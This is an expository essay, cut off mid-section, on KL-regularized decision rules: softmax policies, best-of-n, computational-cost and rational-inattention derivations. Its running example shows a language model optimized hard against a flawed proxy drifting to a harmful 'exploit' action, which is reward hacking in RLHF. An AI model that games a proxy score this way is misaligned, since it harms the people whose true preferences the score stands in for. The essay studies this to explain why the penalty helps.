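# Information-processing costs and proxy uncertainty as rival rationales for KL-regularized decisions

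## What is a KL-regularized decision?

A KL-regularized decision maker balances the score of its actions against a penalty that grows as its behavior moves away from a default, so it may not take the highest-scoring action. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the behavior has moved. Economists and cognitive scientists use this rule to model people who cannot think every option through, and machine-learning engineers use it to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, training raises the model's score on a learned measure of human preference and penalizes the model for moving away from the version it started as. The formula is the same in both uses, but the reasons for it differ, and the reason one accepts for the penalty affects how large it should be.

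### The terms, and an example to carry them

An agent has three possible actions. A is ordinary, B is good, and C is an exploit that does harm but earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring. An action's *true utility* is a number for how much the people concerned want its result. The agent cannot see true utility and instead optimizes a *proxy*, a score that stands in for it. Here the proxy is right about A and B but badly wrong about C.

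A *policy* is a probability distribution over actions. The *reference policy*, written p0, is the default, and the penalty measures how far a policy departs from it. For a language model, an action is a whole reply, and p0 is usually the model before the current round of training.

| | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Proxy score | 0 | 1 | 3 |
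| True utility | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Under the reference policy the proxy looks accurate, averaging 0.102 against an average true utility of 0.094, because C comes up only once in a thousand draws. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar case. Its base model almost always produces a good output, but with small total probability ε it produces one of several bad ones. An automated judge scores the bad outputs above the good one by a margin γ, although they are actually worse by 1. On samples from the base model, the judge's average error is only ε(1+γ), small enough to pass a spot check. But a model optimized hard for the judge's score ends up producing bad outputs almost exclusively.

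KL divergence compares two policies action by action:

KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / p0(a) )

The sum runs over all actions, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The result is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. A policy that always takes one action a costs log(1/p0(a)) nats, which comes to 0.11 for always choosing A, 2.3 for B and 6.9 for C. Rare actions are expensive. An action that p0 never takes is infinitely expensive, so a KL-regularized agent never takes it either, whatever its score. (KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, since KL(p‖p0) and KL(p0‖p) generally differ.)

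### The objective and its solution

The agent chooses the policy p that maximizes

E_p[U] − λ · KL(p‖p0)

where U is the score it optimizes, here the proxy, and E_p[U] is the average score under p. The *temperature* λ is the price, in units of utility, of one nat of departure from p0. At λ = 1, switching to C for good would gain at most 3 units of score and cost 6.9, so the agent will not do it. It can still shift a little probability toward C, and it does.

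The exact answer takes a few lines of algebra. Define a candidate policy

p*(a) = p0(a) · exp(U(a)/λ) / Z,  with Z = Σ p0(a) · exp(U(a)/λ)

where Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy p, take the logarithm of p(a)/p*(a), average it under p and multiply by λ. The result is

λ · KL(p‖p*) = λ · KL(p‖p0) − E_p[U] + λ · log Z

and moving terms across gives

E_p[U] − λ · KL(p‖p0) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(p‖p*).

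The left side is the objective. On the right, λ · log Z does not depend on p, and the other term lowers the value unless p = p*, since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So p* is the unique best policy, and its value is λ · log Z = λ · log E_p0[exp(U/λ)]. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same policy with calculus. It sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and uses the strict concavity of the objective to show that the maximum is unique.

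This choice rule is called softmax, logit, a Gibbs distribution or an exponential tilt. Its inverse temperature is β = 1/λ. Many papers on language models instead write β for the weight on the KL penalty, which is λ here, while others use β for the inverse temperature, as this report does.

Under this rule, the odds of choosing C over A equal the reference odds, 1 to 900, times exp(3β). They don't depend on the other options or the size of the menu. C becomes as likely as A when 3β equals log 900, at β of about 2.27.

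At λ = 1 the choice probabilities are 0.757 for A, 0.226 for B and 0.017 for C. The average proxy score is 0.277 and the KL divergence is 0.104 nats. Subtracting the divergence from the score gives a net value of 0.173, which equals λ · log Z. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call this number the certainty equivalent, meaning the sure payoff that is worth as much to the agent as facing the decision.

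As λ grows without limit, the agent's policy approaches p0 and the value falls to the average score under p0. As λ shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring action and the value rises to that action's score. If several actions tie for the highest score, they keep their relative probabilities from p0.

| λ | β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Average proxy | Average true utility |
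|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.786 | 0.202 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.277 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 1.20 | 0.954 | −0.63 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 6.55 | 2.92 | −4.78 |
| toward 0 | no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.91 | 3 | −5 |

The proxy average increases down the table. True utility rises at first, because probability shifts mostly to B, and peaks near β = 0.85. It then falls as probability shifts to C, because each increase in β multiplies C's weight by the cube of the factor for B. Above β ≈ 1.28 the agent does worse than the reference policy, and above 1.49 its average true utility is negative. Researchers call the regime past the peak "overoptimization".

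Pure maximization can also lead to what Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call distribution collapse, in which a language model trained on reward alone puts all its probability on the single best text, or on the few that tie. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, they argue that this would be unwelcome even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a model that can produce only one text is no longer a useful model of language.

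### A price or a budget

One can also cap the total KL divergence instead of penalizing each nat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, formulates training as maximizing the average score subject to KL(p‖p0) ≤ K, where K is the *KL budget*. The solution has the same exponential form, with λ set so that KL(p‖p0) = K.

To see why, suppose p* is the best policy for a given λ and has a KL divergence of K nats. Let q be any other policy with a KL divergence of at most K. Because p* is optimal at that λ, q could have a higher average score only if its KL divergence were also higher, which we have ruled out. So no policy within a cap of K nats beats p*. As β rises, the KL divergence of the softmax policy changes at a rate of β times the variance of the score under that policy. This rate is positive as long as the agent still chooses among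 actions with different scores, so KL divergence rises with β, and each cap low enough to bind corresponds to one λ. In the running example, a cap of 0.104 nats corresponds to λ = 1 and a cap of 1.20 nats to λ = 0.5. Above 6.91 nats the cap no longer binds, since even choosing C every time has a KL divergence no higher than that.

The two forms are equivalent for one fixed problem, but a fixed λ and a fixed budget can give different policies when the problem changes. If every proxy score doubles and λ stays at 1, the policy becomes the one in the λ = 0.5 row, and the exploit's share rises from 1.7% to about 20%. If the budget stays at 0.104 nats instead, the policy does not change, because the implied λ doubles along with the scores. The choice of form also matters across situations. Mroueh's budget is an average over all the prompts a language model might receive, with a single λ for all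 of them, so the model uses more nats on prompts where departures raise the proxy score a lot and fewer where they do not.

### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* sampling moves away from p0 without training or an explicit penalty. It draws n samples from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. The number n controls how far the output distribution moves from p0, as β does in the softmax rule.

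How far best-of-n moves has a neat formula. Suppose scores are continuous, so that no two samples tie. Rank each possible output by the fraction u of reference samples that score below it. Under the reference policy u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws the density of u is n·u^(n−1), the usual density for the largest of n independent uniform numbers. The KL divergence is then the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The first part contributes log n. The second is n−1 times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. Hence

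KL = log n − (n−1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.8 for n = 16. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relied on the formula to place their best-of-n experiments on a KL scale, where n = 1,000 comes to about 6 nats and n = 60,000 to about 10. Growth this slow means that best-of-n needs enormous numbers of samples to travel far.

For discrete outputs the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and gave a two-outcome example. If p0 is a fair coin, always choosing the better side gives a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula becomes nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws will rarely include a repeat. Long texts from a language model often meet that condition,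 but the running example does not, because A has probability 0.90. With four draws, the best is C with probability 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.004, B with probability 0.340 and A with probability 0.656. The true KL divergence is 0.22 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

A softmax policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-4, 0.22 nats (β of about 1.27), earns a higher proxy score, 0.376 against 0.352, because it maximizes the expected proxy score at that KL. But its true utility is 0.098, against 0.320 for best-of-4. Best-of-4 does better because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Its result is the same whether the exploit, C, scores 3 or 300, and it can't choose C more often than C appears among the n samples. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* how close best-of-n is to the KL-regularized rule applied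 to ranks. If each score is replaced by its rank under the reference policy, the solution to the penalized problem beats a fresh reference sample less than one percentage point more often than best-of-n does at equal KL.

Ranking does not solve the problem, however. With n = 1,000, the exploit in the example wins 63% of the time and average true utility falls to −2.8. The comparison does show that two policies equally far from p0 can differ greatly in value. Gao and colleagues warn for related reasons against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimized.

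### Two reasons for one penalty

The *information-cost rationale* treats the penalty as the cost of deciding. On this view, p0 is what the agent would do without deliberating, and improving on it takes computation or information, both of which are limited. Ortega and colleagues derive the KL term from axioms about how the costs of a search should add up. They assume that a single number, β, can represent whatever limits the agent, whether time, memory or attention. An agent with more of these resources has a higher β and so does better.

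On the *distrust rationale*, the agent should stay near the reference policy because that policy's ordinary behavior is known to be acceptable, while the proxy is least reliable among outputs the policy rarely produces. Maximizing the proxy would therefore be unwise even if it took no computation. If the proxy were flawless, this reason for a penalty would disappear, however much computation the decision required.

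Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood". They read the rule as Bayesian updating, with p0 as the prior and exp(U/λ) as the evidence. This explains the rule's form, but they concede that it gives little guidance on settings such as the size of λ, which the two rationales do bear on. The same field can use both rationales. Ortega and colleagues, writing on limited computation, also use the formula to represent an agent's distrust of its own model of the world.

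Suppose an observer sees the agent of the running example take action B once. The probability of B was 0.226 whether λ = 1 because deliberation reduces the agent's utility by one unit per nat or because a cautious designer chose that value, so the observation favors neither rationale. Learning all three probabilities from thousands of choices would not help much, because together with p0 they reveal only the differences in score divided by λ. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 at λ = 1 produce exactly the same behavior as scores of 0, 2 and 6 at λ = 2. To tell the rationales apart, the observer has to see whether λ falls when computation becomes easier and the proxy stays the same, or when the proxy improves and computation is no easier.

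## Why would a limit on computation lead to this rule?

For an agent that cannot think every option through, deciding uses up time, energy or memory. This cost could be measured by the number of options the agent looks at or the seconds it spends looking, so its existence alone does not explain a KL penalty. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, argue that under three conditions the cost has to be the logarithm of a probability, and that the KL-regularized rule follows. They begin with physics, because any agent that processes information is a physical system, and changing the state of a physical system takes work.

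### Squeezing a gas

Imagine a box that holds a single molecule of gas, moving about freely. The molecule's position can store the answer to a yes-or-no question, with the upper part of the box meaning yes and the lower part no. Suppose the upper part takes up a fraction p of the volume, so that the molecule is there with probability p. To set the device to yes, a piston pushes up from below until only the upper part is left. If the box stays at a constant temperature T, the work comes to

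W = kT · log(1/p)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Confining the molecule to half the box takes 0.69 kT, and confining it to a thousandth takes 6.9 kT. The work is proportional to the information gained about where the molecule is, a link between information and energy that goes back to the physicist Rolf Landauer.

At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than a computer or a brain uses on any step of reasoning, so this minimum does not limit a real agent. Ortega and Braun use only the form of the formula. They model a coin, a door and a train as boxes of the same kind, each with its own factor in place of kT, and the train has the largest factor. It is hard to see why the formula should hold for the door, since shutting an open door takes the same push however likely it was to be shut already. Justifying the logarithm therefore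 requires an argument that does not depend on gases, and Ortega and Braun give one based on axioms.

### Three conditions and a logarithm

Suppose an agent has narrowed its options down to a set B and wants to narrow them further, to a smaller set A inside B. Write p(A|B) for the probability of A given B, and ρ(A|B) for the cost of this step. Ortega and Braun require three things of the cost:

1. It is a real number that depends on the probability p(A|B) and on nothing else, so that ρ(A|B) = f(p(A|B)) for a single function f.
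2. It adds up over stages. Narrowing down in one go costs as much as doing it in two steps.
3. It is monotonic, meaning that less probable targets cost more.

If one stage has probability p and the next has probability q, the two together have probability pq, so additivity requires f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Say that halving the possibilities costs one unit. Then cutting them to a quarter costs two units and to an eighth three. A thousandth lies between nine and ten halvings, so by monotonicity it costs between nine and ten units, and splitting each halving into smaller equal stages narrows the figure to 9.97. The only functions that satisfy all this are

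f(p) = −(1/β) · log p

where β is a positive constant that the axioms leave open.

An earlier version, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011), placed the same conditions on gains in utility rather than on costs. An agent's choice probabilities then determine its utilities up to scale, so the link between the two is close to a definition. The 2012 version is easier to read as a theory of limited computation, because the cost has its own axioms and the score can come from outside.

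The argument depends mostly on the first two conditions. Under the first, two tasks with equally improbable answers count as equally demanding, even if they require different thinking. Under the second, it makes no difference how the agent organizes its search.

### From one action to a whole policy

So far the formula prices one step of narrowing down, whereas the penalty in the KL-regularized objective prices a change of policy. Before deliberating, the agent's state is the reference policy p0, and pinning down an action a from there costs (1/β) · log(1/p0(a)). After deliberating its state is p, and pinning down the same action costs (1/β) · log(1/p(a)). If costs add up, deliberation has already paid the difference, (1/β) · log(p(a)/p0(a)). Averaging this over the actions the agent goes on to take gives

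(1/β) · KL(p‖p0)

which is the penalty, with λ = 1/β.

In the running example at β = 1, specifying the exploit C takes 6.91 nats under the reference policy and 4.08 after deliberation, a reduction of 2.83. For B the reduction is 0.83. For A it is −0.17, because deliberation makes A less likely. The average reduction, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is 0.104, which is the KL divergence in the earlier table.

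Ortega and Braun treat the score as a discount on the cost of an action. They assign each action a cost φ0(a), such that p0(a) is proportional to exp(−β · φ0(a)), and the score U(a) reduces this cost to φ0(a) − U(a). Putting the reduced cost into the same exponential gives p(a) proportional to p0(a) · exp(β · U(a)), which is softmax choice. Score minus KL cost corresponds to the change in free energy in physics, where free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. The maximum of score minus KL cost is the certainty equivalent.

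At β = 1, the agent in the running example earns an average proxy score of 0.277, but its certainty equivalent is only 0.173. It should therefore accept a sure 0.2 instead of making the decision, because the information-processing cost of deciding exceeds the extra score. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) shows that the same holds within a two-step decision. An agent that first picks a group of options and then an option within the group should compare the groups by their certainty equivalents, not by the average scores it expects to earn in them.

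### What β stands for

In this derivation β is a resource parameter, and 1/β converts nats into utility, as kT converts them into energy. On this reading, an agent with unlimited β has all the resources it could use and maximizes utility, while an agent with β = 0 has none and stays at p0. Ortega and Braun also allow negative values, which make the formula give more weight to worse outcomes, to model a hostile environment or an untrustworthy model of the world.

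In some procedures, β has a concrete meaning. Gottwald and Braun point out that if the "actions" are hypotheses and each hypothesis is scored by the average log-probability it gives the observations, Bayes' rule is exactly the softmax rule with β equal to the number of observations. Psychologists use a random-walk model for choices between two options, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds. This model also gives softmax choice probabilities, with β set by the distance between the bounds, and Ortega and Braun report that β is proportional to the time the decision takes.

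In both cases β increases with a quantity we can count. The relation is less simple for sampling, which is the procedure closest to what people usually mean by searching through options.

### Deciding by drawing samples

Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that draws a candidate action from p0 and accepts it with probability exp(β · (U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest score available. The agent keeps drawing until it accepts a candidate. This procedure, called rejection sampling, makes the accepted action follow the softmax distribution exactly, and the agent never has to compute the normalizing sum Z or list its options. Ortega and colleagues present it as a form of "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough.

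In the running example at β = 1, the agent accepts A one time in 20 and B one time in 7, and it always accepts C. Most draws are A, and the agent rejects most of those, so a decision takes 17 draws on average. In general, the expected number of draws is exp(β · U*)/Z.

| β | KL (nats) | Expected draws | Log of expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 17 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 198 | 5.29 |
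| 4 | 6.55 | 963 | 6.87 |
| no limit | 6.91 | 1,000 | 6.91 |

The agent at β = 1 draws 17 candidates to move 0.104 nats. Taking the logarithm of the expected number of draws and rearranging shows where the rest of the effort goes:

log(expected draws) = KL(p‖p0) + β · (U* − E_p[U])

The last term is β times the gap between the best score and the agent's average score. At β = 1 that gap is 2.72, and adding the KL of 0.104 gives the 2.83 in the table. The gap term is never negative, so the logarithm of the number of draws is never less than KL. At β = 0 both are zero, because the agent always accepts its first draw. At any higher β, they are equal only when every action the agent might accept has the top score. The agent is then searching for members of a fixed target set and rejecting everything else, which is the search model Ortega and colleagues start from.

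The lower bound on the number of samples extends beyond this algorithm to any procedure that draws n samples from p0 and returns one of them. Such a procedure can return an action only if it was drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's probability under p0. So no action becomes more than n times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from p0 is at most log n. An agent that can only sample from its default and choose among the samples therefore needs at least exp(K) draws to move K nats. I think this is the best argument for interpreting KL as a measure of search effort.

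Ortega and colleagues define the cost of a decision as proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, so going from 500 draws to 1,000 adds as much cost as going from one to two. But a computer that takes a millisecond per candidate needs half a second more for the first step and a millisecond more for the second.

The relation between β and the number of draws also depends on the problem. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options, all equally likely under p0, with scores between 0 and 1 obtained by squaring evenly spaced numbers. The number of draws rose roughly in proportion to β, and the number of options made no difference as long as the spread of scores stayed the same. The formula for expected draws gives about 2β in this case, so 200 draws allow a β of about 100 and a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats. In the running example, 200 draws allow a β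 of 2 and a divergence of 1.2 nats. Rescaling the scores there to run from 0 to 1 would raise that β only to 6. The remaining difference arises because top scores are rarer under p0 in the running example, where C comes up once in a thousand draws, than in the simulation, where good options are plentiful.

The agent also has to know U*. Suppose that at β = 1 it knows only that no score exceeds 10, and uses 10 as its target. Its policy and KL divergence stay exactly the same, but the expected number of draws rises from 17 to about 18,500. If it sets the target too low, it is no longer a softmax agent. With a target of 1, it accepts B and C whenever they appear, and C's share falls from 1.7% to 0.2%. An agent that really settled for "good enough" would therefore behave differently from the one in the formula, and in this example rather better, since C is harmful.

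Ortega and Braun had earlier tied β to best-of-n sampling by proving that the choice probabilities of best-of-n and a softmax rule with β = n converge exponentially fast as n grows. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because both rules end up always choosing the top action and so would converge anyway. At n = β = 4 in the running example, best-of-n picks the exploit 0.4% of the time, versus 96% for the softmax rule.

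### Pricing departures from what a system does by itself

Control engineers arrived at the same penalty by another route. In the version that Emanuel Todorov published in 2006 and 2009, p0 describes how a system moves when nobody steers it, which engineers call its passive dynamics. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and pays the KL divergence between those probabilities and the passive ones. Write V(x) for the best total of future reward minus control cost that it can expect from state x. Then

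V(x) = (1/β) · log Σ p0(x'|x) · exp(β · (R(x') + V(x')))

where the sum runs over possible next states x' and R is the reward for reaching one. Planning equations usually contain a maximum over actions, which makes them hard to solve. This one has none, and if z(x) stands for exp(β · V(x)) it becomes

z(x) = Σ p0(x'|x) · exp(β · R(x')) · z(x')

which is linear in z. A planner can solve it by working backward from the final step with nothing more than multiplication and addition. So the KL term makes planning easier to compute here, which is an odd property for something meant to stand for the cost of computing.

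Bert Kappen's path-integral control, published in 2005, covers continuous motion with random disturbances. For a single step, suppose that a drifting boat moves by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and that steering shifts the average by u without changing the spread. The KL divergence between the steered and drifting movements is u²/(2σ²). With σ at one meter, the penalty is half a nat for a one-meter shift and two nats for a two-meter shift. It grows with the square of the shift, much as engineers commonly penalize effort by the square of the force applied. But it also shrinks in rougher water, so that with σ at two meters the same one-meter shift adds only an eighth of a nat. Rough water doesn't reduce the fuel needed to steer, so the penalty matches fuel use only if λ rises with the variance of the disturbance. The penalty also does not depend on how much computation went into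 choosing the steering angle, and is the same whether a helmsman reads the angle off a printed card or spends an hour working it out.

Ortega and Braun recover Todorov's recursion as a special case of their own theory, but they interpret the default distribution p0 differently. They attribute the randomness to the agent's limited deliberation, and the world itself may be entirely deterministic. The equations are the same, so the interpretation depends on where p0 comes from. The penalty measures how much the agent intervenes when p0 comes from physics, but it can measure how much the agent deliberates when p0 comes from habit.

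A further possibility is that the price is for communication. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani (2011) used information theory to study the flow of information around the cycle of observing and acting. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, note that one can read the KL term as a limit on a channel that carries instructions to whatever carries out the action. Picture an operator who directs a robot arm by radio. If the arm has a default routine, the operator needs only a short message for something the arm often does anyway and a long one for something it rarely does. The length depends on how improbable the instruction is under the default, which is what KL measures, and not at all on how long the operator took to decide. (When the default is the agent's own average behavior, this becomes the mutual-information cost used in rational inattention.)

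### Problems with few nats and much search

KL divergence from a default is not a reliable measure of the computation a decision requires. An agent that starts out evenly split on whether White can force a win from a given chess position needs to move at most 0.69 nats to reach the right answer, but finding that answer may take hours of search. Reciting a memorized ten-digit phone number takes no search, yet it is a departure of 23 nats from a default that picks digits at random.

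The phone number example has a good reply, because the reference policy is meant to contain what the agent already knows, and once it does, the departure is zero. The chess example is harder to answer, because the work lies in checking whether an answer is right. Ortega and colleagues assume in their basic search algorithm that evaluating any option takes a constant number of steps, so the KL term can at best reflect how many candidates are evaluated, not how much work each one takes. One could get more nats by treating whole plans of play as the options, but then the computation assigned to answering depends on how one describes the question.

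The amount of computation also depends on how the options are arranged. Finding one particular item among 1,024 equally likely ones always means a KL divergence of 6.93 nats, or ten bits, from the prior. If the items are sorted, an agent can find it by halving the list ten times, but otherwise it has to check them one by one, about 500 on average.

Gottwald and Braun built a more general theory of decision costs around this difference. Their basic unit, the elementary computation, moves a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one (when the default is not uniform, the comparison is relative to p0). Economists call the reverse operation a Pigou–Dalton transfer, which moves income from someone richer to someone poorer. Any measure that rises with every elementary computation counts as a possible cost. KL divergence is one of infinitely many such measures, and two of them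 can rank the same pair of distributions differently. Starting from a uniform default over three options, an agent might end with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or with 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. No series of elementary computations leads from one of these to the other. The first has the higher KL divergence, but the second has the higher cost when cost is the sum of the inverse squares of the probabilities.

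KL divergence is the only measure in this family, up to a constant factor, that is additive in the sense of Ortega and Braun's second condition. Gottwald and Braun proved that a large class of the other measures assign a decision made in one go at least as high a value as the same decision made in stages. Counting failed draws shows why this is realistic. Blind search for a target with probability 1/1,000 fails 999 times on average. An agent that can first find a group with probability 1/100, and then search within it for a target with probability 1/10, fails an average of 99 times and then 9 times, or 108 in all. The additivity axiom rules out such reductions in search by assumption, but finding them is a large part of what clever algorithms do.

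Gottwald and Braun suggest that this is a reason to take KL seriously. If splitting up a decision can only lower its cost, and KL is the cost that no further splitting lowers, then KL may be an unavoidable part of every method's cost. Repeatedly halving a sorted list reaches that minimum exactly, with ten questions for ten bits. They describe this argument as evidence, not a theorem, and in 2019 they left open which cost functions always contain a KL term.

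They did prove that as β rises, with the score and the default held fixed, the softmax policy moves along a path on which uncertainty relative to p0 falls at every point. For a given problem, a higher β therefore takes more resources under every cost measure in their family. How much more depends on the measure, and setting λ from the price of computing requires knowing that amount.

Accounting for several resources at once is a further problem. Gottwald and Braun (2020) observe that a cost depending only on where the agent starts and ends can represent processing time alone, but cannot weigh time against memory and power consumption. Doing so would require assumptions about the process itself.

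### Choosing a program, or choosing how long to think

Other theories of limited agents do model the process of computation. *Bounded optimality*, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in 1995, looks for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. It requires no reference policy and does not single out softmax choice. In the running example, a program that always returns B is as short and as fast as one that always returns A, though the KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.3 nats for B and 0.11 for A. Gottwald and Braun answer that programs are far more detailed than the choice probabilities in their theory, and that they can account for the machine by allowing only policies it can produce. With that restriction, however, the best policy need not be the softmax one.

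In *metareasoning*, the agent also decides how much to think. It maximizes utility minus the time or memory that its search uses. Ortega and Braun give an example in which an agent draws numbers between 1 and 10 from an urn and keeps the largest. Each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, and the expected gain from another draw keeps shrinking, so the best sample size is 35. The penalty here applies to each draw, whereas a KL penalty would apply to each nat. Penalizing each draw seems more natural for an agent that is penalized for each second it uses.

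Ortega and colleagues object to metareasoning as a foundation. Weighing utility against the cost of thinking is itself an optimization problem, usually a harder one than the original, and solving it has a cost that the agent would also have to weigh, and so on without end. But the same objection applies to an agent that maximizes score minus KL cost, as Gottwald and Braun acknowledge in their 2020 paper.

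The usual reply is that the agent does not solve the penalized problem. It searches for the best action until time runs out unexpectedly, then acts on what it has found. An observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and the cost of deliberation, even though the agent never considered one. Rejection sampling, for example, yields the KL trade-off exactly without any reasoning about costs, although the agent must already have the acceptance rule. Gottwald and Braun accept this "as if" reading and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which limits what an engine can do but does not explain how to build one.

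If that is right, the KL penalty describes what limited agents do, and we can check it against their behavior. An agent that samples until it is interrupted should show a higher β when it gets more time on the same kind of problem. The theory does not require its β to stay the same when the problem changes, and the two searches with 200 draws suggest that it will not, since one reached a β of about 100 and the other a β of 2.

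## Why do random utility and rational inattention give the same formula?

Economists were fitting the softmax rule, which they call the multinomial logit model, to data on jobs, housing and travel decades before Ortega and Braun derived it from the cost of processing information. Its best-known justification involves no cost of deciding. Several very different kinds of chooser follow the same formula, so the fact that people follow it is weak evidence about why they do.

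### Choices that look random only from outside

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that a person comparing two things draws a value for each at random and picks the one with the higher value. Economists turned this into the *random utility* model, in which option i gives the chooser a utility of v_i + ε_i. The chooser knows both parts and takes the option with the highest total, but an observer knows only v_i, so the choice looks random to the observer. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person whose tastes vary from day to day is formally the same as a population of people with fixed but different tastes who each choose once. Choices in such a population vary even though nobody makes a mistake.

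The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of ε. If ε is normally distributed, they take the probit form. Softmax requires the extreme-value distribution, under which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x/λ)). The standard deviation of ε is then about 1.28λ.

To see where softmax comes from, convert each option's total utility U into a waiting time, exp(−U/λ). Higher utility means a shorter wait, so the chosen option is the one whose alarm rings first. With extreme-value noise, the probability that option i's alarm has not rung by time x is exp(−x · e^(v_i/λ)), which describes an alarm that rings at a constant rate of e^(v_i/λ). When several such alarms run at once, the chance that a given one rings first is its share of the total rate:

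P(i) = e^(v_i/λ) / Σ e^(v_j/λ)

Adding λ · log p0(i) to each v_i gives the KL-regularized rule. In the running example at λ = 1, the average utilities of A, B and C become −0.11, −1.31 and −3.91, and their alarms ring at rates of 0.900, 0.269 and 0.020. The exploit C rings first 1.7% of the time, as before. If the noise averages zero, the highest noisy utility averages 0.173, the certainty equivalent derived earlier.

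On the random utility reading, the low reference probability of C means that choosers dislike it, and λ measures how much their tastes vary in ways the observer cannot see, so giving them faster computers would not change λ.

McFadden proved that if the noise terms are independent and all follow the same distribution, only the extreme-value distribution gives this formula. John Yellott published a proof of the same result in 1977.

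### Luce's axiom and Debreu's buses

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the formula in 1959 without assuming any noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the menu, an axiom called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Let w(x) be the odds of choosing x over a fixed option r. By the axiom, w(x) is the same on every menu. Since the probabilities sum to one, the probability of x is w(x) divided by the sum of w over the menu, and writing w as exp(v/λ) gives softmax. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that any set of probabilities of this form can come from a random utility model.

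The economist Gérard Debreu objected the same year with an example now known as the red-bus, blue-bus problem. A commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of red bus to train stay at 1 to 1, and the odds of blue bus to train are the same because the commuter does not care about color. Each option therefore gets a third, which raises the buses' total share from 1/2 to 2/3. Shares of 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus would be more plausible.

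Random utility can produce those shares if the two buses' noise terms move together, so that someone who feels like taking a bus today feels the same about both. McFadden makes this point with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color. People who prefer the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other, so the second bicycle takes its share almost entirely from the first. Debreu's objection therefore applies to logit, which assumes independent noise, but not to random utility in general.

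The KL-regularized rule can give either result, depending on the reference policy p0. If p0 gives each listed option equal weight, each has a share of 1/3. If p0 gives the train half the weight and divides the rest equally between the buses, the shares are 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus.

### Paying to find out

Matějka and McKay say in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for noise to follow the extreme-value distribution. They derive logit without assuming any noise distribution, starting from *rational inattention*, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims set out in 1998 and 2003. In this theory, people could learn everything relevant to a decision, but attention is costly, so they choose what to find out and how precisely.

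Consider a commuter who can take a train worth 0.5 to her or a bus worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. She believes that the bus is fast on 40% of days. She decides in two stages. First she chooses how to inform herself, whether by checking the timetable, asking a neighbor or not bothering. In the model she may pick any rule that assigns probabilities to signals in each state of the world, and once she receives a signal she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Then she takes the option with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. She chooses the signal rule that maximizes her average payoff minus

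λ · (entropy of her initial beliefs − average entropy of her beliefs after the signal)

Entropy, −Σ P · log P, measures uncertainty. It is 0.67 nats for beliefs of 40% and 60%, and zero for certainty. Matějka and McKay motivate an information cost based on entropy with the example of a person who asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each with the same cost. The expected number of questions is proportional to the uncertainty she removes.

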